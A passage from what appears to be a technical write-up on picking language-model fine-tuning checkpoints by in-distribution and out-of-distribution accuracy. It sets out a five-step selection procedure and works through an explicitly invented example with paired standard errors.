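Results varied around the averages. In the maths runs, the checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy beat the last one in 9 of 19 set-ups and did worse in the other 10. The learning rate fell steadily until the end of every run, so only the last checkpoint benefited fully from the small final steps. With a constant learning rate, the last checkpoint might be easier to beat.

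The results from Chang and colleagues are a good reason to doubt small gains in ID accuracy from picking a checkpoint. But Chang and colleagues did not study selection for OOD accuracy, so their results don't show that the last checkpoint is safe on shifted data. On the arithmetic card game, LLaMA's OOD accuracy fell by about half between its peak and the end of SFT, far more than the optimism they measured.

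### A procedure for choosing

1. State the preference before looking at any scores. This means choosing q or a floor, deciding how much each kind of error costs, and naming the OOD tests that represent the expected shift.
2. Divide both the ID and the OOD questions into a selection set and a reporting set, keeping related questions together. If the aim is to estimate accuracy on unfamiliar sources, take the two OOD sets from different sources.
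3. Score every checkpoint on the selection sets, along with the base model, and apply the stated preference.
4. Score the chosen checkpoint, the last checkpoint and the base model on the reporting sets. Do this once, and report both accuracies for all three, with paired errors for the differences.
5. If the chosen checkpoint isn't clearly better than the last one by the stated preference, keep the last one. If neither is clearly better than the base model, fine-tuning hasn't been worthwhile.

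Suppose the accuracies in the invented run come from the reporting sets, and the paired standard error between any two checkpoints is 1.2 pp on each set. A team that expects 20% of inputs to be shifted would have chosen checkpoint 4, which has an expected accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 70.2% for the last checkpoint, at (74, 55). The standard error of this difference is √((0.8 × 1.2)² + (0.2 × 1.2)²), or about 1.0 pp, so the 1.2 pp lead is too small to justify preferring checkpoint 4.

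A team that expects half of its inputs to be shifted would have chosen checkpoint 3, which has 67.5% accuracy on that mix, compared with 64.5% for the last checkpoint. The standard error is now about 0.8 pp, so the 3.0 pp lead is a good reason to keep the earlier checkpoint.
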